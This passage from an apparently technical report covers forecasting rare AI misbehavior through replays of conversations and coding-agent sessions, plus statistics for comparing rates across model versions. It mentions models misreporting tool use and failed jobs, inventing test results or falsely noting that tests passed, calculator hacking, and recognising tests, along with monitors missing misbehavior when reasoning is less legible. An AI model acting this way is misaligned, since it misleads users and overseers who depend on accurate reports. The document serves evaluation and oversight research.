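The standard tests were easy to recognize by their format, such as exam-style questions. Replays of real conversations lack most of these cues, but the similar percentages don't prove that replays are indistinguishable from production. A detector given one conversation at a time might miss differences that would be obvious with the original and the replay side by side. Even an undetected replay can predict production rates inaccurately, as the miss on calculator hacking shows.

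Explicit suspicion was less than half as common in replays as in production. In an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one participant suggested that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious. This would explain the difference if such surprises were less common in the replays.

The close match between replay and production for GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, an AI news publication, references to being tested appeared much more often in Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Astra puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of Astra less useful.

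### Replaying coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because a session can include hundreds of tool calls, many of which change files or contact other systems. Giving an unreleased model real access could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex. The model simulating the tools had access to the original session, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time.

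A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared the real ending of a session with a simulated one and guessed which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, very close to the 50% expected from random guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar test in which the judge picked the original 52.5% of the time.

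The judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, which gave rates of misbehavior that OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. But the original session helps the simulator less when the new model acts very differently, so replays may be least realistic for new kinds of action, which developers most want to discover.

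When OpenAI replayed coding sessions with GPT-5.5 before release, it graded misbehavior on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 appeared in 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and level 4 never appeared. The grader did well on familiar problems, correctly flagging 21 real level-3 transcripts 97.6% of the time over repeated runs. But when OpenAI removed the description of a problem from the grader's instructions, it graded fewer than half of the level-3 cases as level 3, although it graded 95% as level 2 or higher. People mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed a severe but unfamiliar behavior.

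*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related system for customer-service agents at the bank Nubank. It also replaces tools that could change data with simulated ones, and it can run 100 test sessions in under ten minutes. It has caught failed tool calls, but it can't test delays, lasting changes to data or the behavior of the systems behind the tools. A batch of 100 sessions will probably reveal only fairly common faults.

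### Replays with public conversations

Outside auditors usually have no access to production traffic, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these chats with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to predict how often behaviors would occur in production. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior.

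In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who had both worked on the original study, extended the experiment to five models and 19 behaviors. They found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, and the replays reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to production. Errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviors, such as lying about tools, than for the others. WildChat is of little use for predicting these six, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages.

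Public conversations also let auditors compare companies on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehavior in artificial scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common failures, such as made-up facts, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious ones. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

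An auditor's own forecasts would probably be less accurate than these results suggest. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's full production safety systems, which an outsider may be unable to reproduce. Auditors also usually can't read a model's reasoning. As in the original study, withholding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error only modestly, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Most importantly, an auditor can't check a forecast unless the developer publishes its production rates. As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have published such a check.

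### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI called its replay estimates for GPT-5.5 experimental and said they sometimes had significant biases. The replays showed an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that the software for removing identifying information had caused false positives. The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate such a flaw has to assume the worst until it has done so.

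By the next release, the replays had become more faithful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 was replayed on its own ChatGPT conversations, and chance could explain most of the differences. But OpenAI had changed its procedure too much to fairly compare its earlier published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the production rates, so those forecasts remain unchecked.

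Agreement within chance is also weak evidence for rare behaviors. With *a* cases in the replay and *b* in production, OpenAI's method treats a difference as consistent with chance if it is smaller than a factor of

e^(1.645 √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)).

This factor is about 1.3 with 100 cases in each, but about 5 with two cases in each, so a replay wrong by a factor of four could easily pass.

OpenAI's forecast for harassment fell from 56 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of this apparent improvement probably came from the change in procedure. When OpenAI replayed conversations with both models in the same way, it found no significant difference in harassment between them.

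Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra had lower "monitorability" than Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehavior from its reasoning. Some of the decrease in flags could therefore come from the grader missing more of Astra's misbehavior.

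### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

Replay can reveal only the failures that the sampled conversations trigger. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does for answers. This would still miss failures that arise only from abilities the old model lacked, if the old conversations never call for them.

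## Comparing rates between model versions when traffic changes

The measured rate of a rare behavior can differ between two model versions because of a change in the model's behavior, what users ask for, or the classifier's mistakes. It can also differ by chance, which is the easiest of these causes to quantify.

### How much data a comparison takes

Suppose two versions handle equal amounts of traffic and the developer finds 20 events, 6 from the old version and 14 from the new one. If both versions had the same base rate, each event would be equally likely to come from either, like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses give a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. The developer therefore can't rule out chance, even though the new version's count is more than double the old one's.

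More generally, suppose the old version handles *n*₀ interactions at a base rate *p*₀ and the new one handles *n*₁ at *p*₁. Given the total number of events, the number that come from the new version follows a binomial distribution, in which each event comes from the new version with probability

*q* = *n*₁*p*₁ ÷ (*n*₀*p*₀ + *n*₁*p*₁).

If the two rates are equal, *q* is the new version's share of the traffic. In *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020) describe this test as a way for Microsoft to check whether new software makes its cloud machines fail more often. They note that the unknown base rate drops out, so the test works the same way however rare the failures are.

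The binomial test is conservative when counts are small. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) repeats an example in which a buyer found no weed seeds in a sample of clover seed taken before shipping and three in an equal sample on arrival. The binomial test gives a *p*-value of 0.25, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven if nothing changed. The paper's alternative, which doesn't treat the total as fixed, gives 0.09. In the paper's calculations, the alternative was more powerful and rarely exceeded the intended false-alarm rate, though the two tests differ little when counts are large. When two model versions have equal traffic, the smallest total that can give a binomial *p*-value below 0.05 is six events, all from one version.

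To plan a comparison, let λ be the expected number of events from the old version and *R* the new rate divided by the old one. With equal traffic, the difference between the two counts has a mean of (*R* − 1)λ and a standard deviation of √((*R* + 1)λ). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of about 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that, the mean difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations higher:

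(*R* − 1)λ ÷ √((*R* + 1)λ) = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.

Solving for λ gives

λ ≈ 7.85 × (*R* + 1) ÷ (*R* − 1)²,

a special case of a formula from Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*. For a doubling, λ is 7.85 × 3 ÷ 1, or about 23.5 events. At one event in a million interactions, that takes 23.5 million interactions per version. For a 20% rise, λ is 7.85 × 2.2 ÷ 0.04, or about 432 events and 432 million interactions per version.

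| New rate ÷ old rate | New version's share of events | Interactions per version | Time if 100 million a month are split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 8 million | 5 days |
| 2 | 67% | 23.5 million | 2 weeks |
| 1.5 | 60% | 78 million | 7 weeks |
| 1.2 | 55% | 432 million | 9 months |
| 1.1 | 52% | 1.6 billion | Nearly 3 years |

These figures assume perfect labels and independent events. They also rely on a normal approximation. According to Pena (2012), this approximation gives smaller samples than the exact test and may fall slightly short of the intended power. For a doubling of the rate, the exact binomial test has about 77% power with 23.5 million interactions per version and needs about 25 million to reach 80%.

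The developer may have years of logs from the old version, but even if the old rate were known exactly, detecting a doubling would take about 16 million interactions with the new version. Developers who release cautiously may give the new version only 1% of traffic at first. In the running example that is a million interactions a month, enough for an 80% chance of detecting about a sixfold increase.

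Power depends on the number of events, so adding interactions without events increases it little. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated tests of whether a rare outcome is related to another variable. When the number of events was fixed, a larger total sample didn't improve power, which stayed between 50% and 60% for two standard tests. With 500 events, every test had 100% power. In one comparison, a subsample containing 2% of the data did nearly as well as the full sample. A developer studying what distinguishes events from ordinary interactions can therefore keep every event and only a small random sample of the rest.

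Clustered events cause extra false alarms. If events come in runs of five, as in an earlier example, the variance of each count is five times what the test assumes, and a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 38% of the time. Pandey and colleagues found a case in which grouped failures improved the test's trade-off between false alarms and misses, but they compared miss rates at the same actual false-alarm rate. A developer who sets the level to 5% may get a very different actual false-alarm rate. Counting each run as one incident corrects the false-alarm rate, but there are only a fifth as many incidents as events, so detecting a doubling takes about 118 million interactions per version.

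### When the traffic mix changes

A difference that is far too large for chance can still say nothing about the model. Suppose agent work grows from 10% to 40% of traffic when the new version arrives, and the new version is better at both kinds of work:

| | Old share of traffic | Old events per million | New share of traffic | New events per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work | 10% | 5.0 | 40% | 4.0 |
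| Chat | 90% | 0.5 | 60% | 0.4 |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.95 | 100% | 1.84 |

The rate falls by 20% in each stratum, but the overall rate nearly doubles, a reversal known as *Simpson's paradox*. The overall rate rises because agent work has ten times the rate of chat and now makes up far more of the traffic.

*Standardization* removes the effect of the mix by applying the new version's rates to the old version's traffic:

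0.10 × 4.0 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.76 events per million.

With the old traffic mix, the new version's rate is 0.76, which is 20% below the old version's 0.95. With the new mix, the rates are 2.30 for the old version and 1.84 for the new one, also a 20% fall. The two percentages agree only because both strata, agent work and chat, improved by the same proportion. If agent work had improved and chat had worsened, the choice of mix could decide which version looked better, so developers should choose the mix before they see the results.

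The unadjusted figure still matters because, with 100 million interactions a month, the number of events rises from 95 to 184, and the developer has to deal with all of them.

Standardized comparisons also need more data. After a month, the developer would have overwhelming evidence that the overall rate had risen, because the increase from 95 to 184 events is more than five standard errors. The standardized count falls from 95 to 76, but that difference has a standard error of about 13, so chance could easily explain it and it is only weak evidence that the model had improved.

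*Reweighting* gives the same result by counting each event according to how common its stratum was in the old traffic:

weight = old share of traffic ÷ new share of traffic.

Each agent event gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, and each chat event gets 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5. The new month's 160 agent events and 24 chat events then count as 40 + 36 = 76 events. If the traffic differs in many ways at once, such as language, task and customer, the developer can train a model to predict whether an interaction came from the old or the new period, then give more weight to interactions that resemble the old traffic.

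Either method corrects only for differences the developer has measured. Suppose agent work consists of short tasks, with 2 events per million, and long tasks, with 12 per million. If 30% of the old version's agent tasks were long, its overall rate for agent work was 5 per million. Suppose the new version lowers both rates by 20%, but half of its agent tasks are long. The overall rate rises to 5.6 per million, and a developer who records only "agent work" and "chat" will conclude that the model got worse at agent work.

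Adding more strata reduces this problem but leaves fewer events in each. Splitting the running example's 100 monthly events into 50 equal strata leaves about two per stratum, too few to compare. Weights can also become extreme. If one kind of task shrinks from 5% of traffic to 0.1%, each of its events gets a weight of 50, so a single event could count more than half as much as all the others combined. The developer can merge similar strata, provided it does so before looking at the counts. It can also use a statistical model that pulls the rates of small strata toward the average, which makes the estimates steadier but hides a stratum that really is unusual.

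Strata should be based only on things the model couldn't have influenced, such as the user's first request. Suppose the new version takes twice as many steps to finish a task, and each extra step is another chance to misbehave. Comparing only sessions of the same length would leave out part of the harm that the new version causes.

Tasks that only the new version can do have no old rate to compare with. If the new version is the first that can send email, and 5 million email interactions a month produce 20 events per million, those interactions add 100 events a month. Standardizing to the old mix gives these tasks a weight of zero, so the comparison omits all 100 events. The developer should publish the standardized rate for the tasks both versions can do, and a separate rate and count for the new tasks.

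### Variation under a single model

Rates can change considerably while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared week-to-week changes within each of three ChatGPT deployments with the changes from one release to the next. For the median behavior, the changes within a deployment were larger, and only above the 75th percentile did the changes between releases exceed them. A moderate difference between the week before a release and the week after is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused it, but a very large difference is stronger evidence.

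The comparison doesn't isolate ordinary changes in traffic. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during the deployments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these could have changed the rates. Chance probably contributed too. The sample of about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations covers 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if spread evenly. A behavior with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would then appear in the sample less than once a week on average, and its measured weekly rate would vary even if the true rate stayed constant. The researchers left out the weeks with the smallest samples, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

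If the true rate varies from week to week, more traffic can't make up for too few weeks. Suppose it varies independently each week, with a standard deviation of 30%. Comparing four weeks of the old version with four weeks of the new one then leaves a standard error of about 21%, even with unlimited traffic. Detecting a 20% rise with 80% power would take about 35 weeks of each version. In practice it often takes even longer, because a holiday or a new customer can affect several weeks in a row.

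### When the classifier's errors change

A rise in flags can come entirely from the classifier. Take a better classifier than the one in the earlier examples, with 10 false flags per million event-free interactions and a sensitivity of 90%. If the false-positive rate rises to 15 per million while the model's behavior stays the same, a month of the running example changes as follows:

| | Before | After |
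|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 100 |
| True flags | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All flags | 1,090 | 1,590 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 5.7% |

Flags rise by 46%, which is nearly ten standard errors. A developer who applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old false-positive rate would report about 656 events instead of 100.

Keeping the same classifier doesn't prevent this, because its error rates depend on the text it classifies. A new model version may phrase its reports differently, or write longer reasoning that contains more sentences resembling an admission. The judge model's provider may also update it without the developer noticing.

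Rerunning the current classifier on the old logs separates these causes. If it flags 1,590 of the old interactions instead of 1,090, the classifier has changed. If it still flags 1,090, the increase comes from something in the new logs, which could be more events or more text that the classifier mistakes for events. People then have to read the flagged transcripts to find out which. At one a minute, one reviewer could read all 2,680 from both months in less than six working days. The developer should mix the two sets and hide which version produced each transcript, since reviewers who expect the new version to be worse may judge it more harshly.

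The classifier's sensitivity may also change between versions. If the new version explains its actions less clearly, the classifier may miss more of its events, and the confirmed count will fall even though behavior hasn't improved. Reading the flags won't reveal this, because it leaves out the events the classifier missed. Planted cases can reveal it if the developer writes some in each version's style.

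### Comparisons that isolate the model

Adjusting for traffic afterwards is always incomplete, so it is better to compare the versions on the same traffic from the start. There are several ways to do this:

| Design | Differences it removes | Differences it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of live traffic | Users, tasks and calendar time, apart from chance | Users switching versions or adapting; effects of one version on the other |
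| Both versions available at once, with users choosing | Calendar time | Which users choose each version, and for which tasks |
| Both versions answer the same conversation openings | Users, tasks and everything said before the response | Later turns, users' reactions, unrealistic replay conditions, new tasks |

*Random assignment* is the strongest design for measuring what happens in real use. Each user is assigned to a version by chance, so on average the two groups have the same mix of people and tasks, and are alike even in ways that nobody recorded. Assigning users is usually better than assigning single interactions, because a conversation that alternates between versions can't be attributed to either one. The analysis then has to treat each user as a cluster.

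Some users will switch to the version they weren't assigned. Removing them would bias the comparison, since they may have the hardest tasks. The developer should compare the groups as assigned, even though this dilutes the difference. If the new version doubles the rate and 20% of its group's traffic goes back to the old version, the group's rate is only 1.8 times the old version's. Detecting that difference takes about 34 million interactions per group instead of 23.5 million.

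Users also adapt to a new version. They may give a coding agent longer jobs and check its work less often as they come to trust it, or start asking for proof after they catch it inventing test results. A two-week experiment would miss most of these changes. The versions can also affect each other. If both work on the same code, the new version may repeat the old version's false note that the tests passed.

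When users choose between versions, both versions run during the same weeks, so a holiday or a news event affects them equally. But the people who choose each version may differ in ways that affect the measured rate more than the version does. Gu and colleagues illustrate their tests with a 1985 study of heart disease in women after menopause, which shows how misleading such differences can be. The study found 30 cases in about 54,300 person-years among women who took hormones, and 60 in about 51,500 among those who didn't. The rate was about half as high with hormones, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Yet later randomized trials found no such protection, probably in part because the women who chose hormones were healthier to begin with. Comparisons between models in Transluce's data on coding agents could mislead in the same way, because each model ran on a different, non-random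 set of sessions.

*Shared conversation openings*, the basis of deployment simulation, give both versions the same requests, which can also make the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version misbehaves on 100 openings and the new one on 120. If these counts came from separate samples, the difference could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.2). But if both versions misbehave on the same 90 openings, then only the old version misbehaves on 10 others, and only the new version on 30. If the versions were equally prone to misbehave, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

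Pairing helps this much only if particular requests tend to trigger the behavior in both versions. If every request has the same tiny chance of triggering it, the two versions will almost never fail on the same request, and pairing won't make the comparison more precise.

Both versions also have to answer under the same replay conditions. Otherwise, an error in the replay could look like a change in the model. Openings from the old version's conversations may favor one version, so the developer can check whether the result holds with openings from the new version's conversations, if it is already in use.

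### Testing many behaviors, many times

A developer that tracks 20 behaviors and tests each one weekly for four weeks runs 80 tests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect four false alarms even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 98%.

Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, called the *Bonferroni correction*, keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Each test then needs a *p*-value below 0.000625. This makes real changes harder to detect, so detecting a doubling would take about 54 million interactions per version instead of 23.5 million.

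*False-discovery control* is less strict. It limits the average share of reported changes that are false, rather than the chance of reporting even one. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the developer sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* at which the *p*-value is no larger than

*k* × (allowed share of false reports) ÷ *m*.

It then reports every behavior up to that rank. Suppose the five smallest of 20 *p*-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.04, the others are all above 0.1, and the developer allows 10% false reports. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so it reports the first four behaviors. It would report five without correction and only one with the Bonferroni correction. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related tests.

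This suits a routine screen, where engineers will look into every reported change. It is less suitable for a behavior such as deleting a customer's data, which a developer may want to investigate after a single confirmed case, whatever the *p*-value.

Repeatedly checking one behavior as its data accumulate also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four equally spaced checks at the 5% level give a total false-alarm rate of about 13%, and someone who keeps checking forever will eventually get a false alarm. *Always-valid* tests, one kind of which works like a series of fair bets, allow any number of checks without raising the false-alarm rate above the chosen level.

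Suppose the versions have equal traffic and the developer wants to detect a doubling. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 4/3 each time an event comes from the new version, and multiplies it by 2/3 each time one comes from the old version. If the rates are equal, both outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the developer looks. If 15 of the first 18 events come from the new version, the score is

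(4/3)¹⁵ × (2/3)³ ≈ 22,

and the developer can stop and report a rise. To keep the same 5% limit across 20 behaviors, it would wait for a score of 400.

This flexibility requires more data. If the rate has doubled, the score has an 80% chance of reaching 20 within roughly 27 million interactions per version, while a test for a rise with one planned check would need about 19 million. The bet also has to suit the size of the change. With these multipliers, the score tends to shrink when the true rise is only 20%, so the test would probably never detect it. Averaging the scores from several bets, each suited to a different rise, avoids relying on one guess.

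None of these corrections protects against a change in traffic or in the classifier. If the share of agent work keeps growing, an always-valid test of the overall rate will eventually raise an alarm. The rate will have risen, but the alarm won't show that the model caused the increase.

### When a different rate means a different disposition

A model's *disposition* toward a behavior is its tendency to produce that behavior in a given situation. For a single prompt, this is the elicitation probability. A higher rate is evidence that the disposition changed only if the increase would have been unlikely otherwise. A 40% rise in the week after a release is weak evidence if weekly rates often moved that much under the old model. The same rise is much stronger evidence if users were randomly assigned to versions and reviewers confirmed the flags without knowing which version they were reading.

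Even then, the cause may be something that changed along with the model, such as its standing instructions, its tools or a safety filter. A developer can replay the same conversation openings with each model under both the old and new instructions. If both models misbehave equally often under the new instructions, the instructions are the likely cause.

A rate can also change because the model has become more capable. Suppose the old version fails 1 million jobs a month, as in the earlier example, the new version fails 500,000, and both misreport 1 in 10,000 of their failures. Misreported failures fall from 100 to 50 a month. A perfectly run randomized experiment would correctly find that the rate has halved, even though the new version is no more honest about its failures than the old one.

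Comparing the rates per failed job doesn't fully settle this, because the jobs the new version still fails are probably harder, and a failure on a hard job may be easier to misreport. The developer can instead give both versions the same records of jobs that have already failed and ask each to write the report. Detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would take about 470,000 such records, roughly half the number the old version produces in a month. If the new version misreports fewer of them under the same instructions, and reviewers confirm the difference, that is good evidence that its disposition has changed, at least for failures like these.
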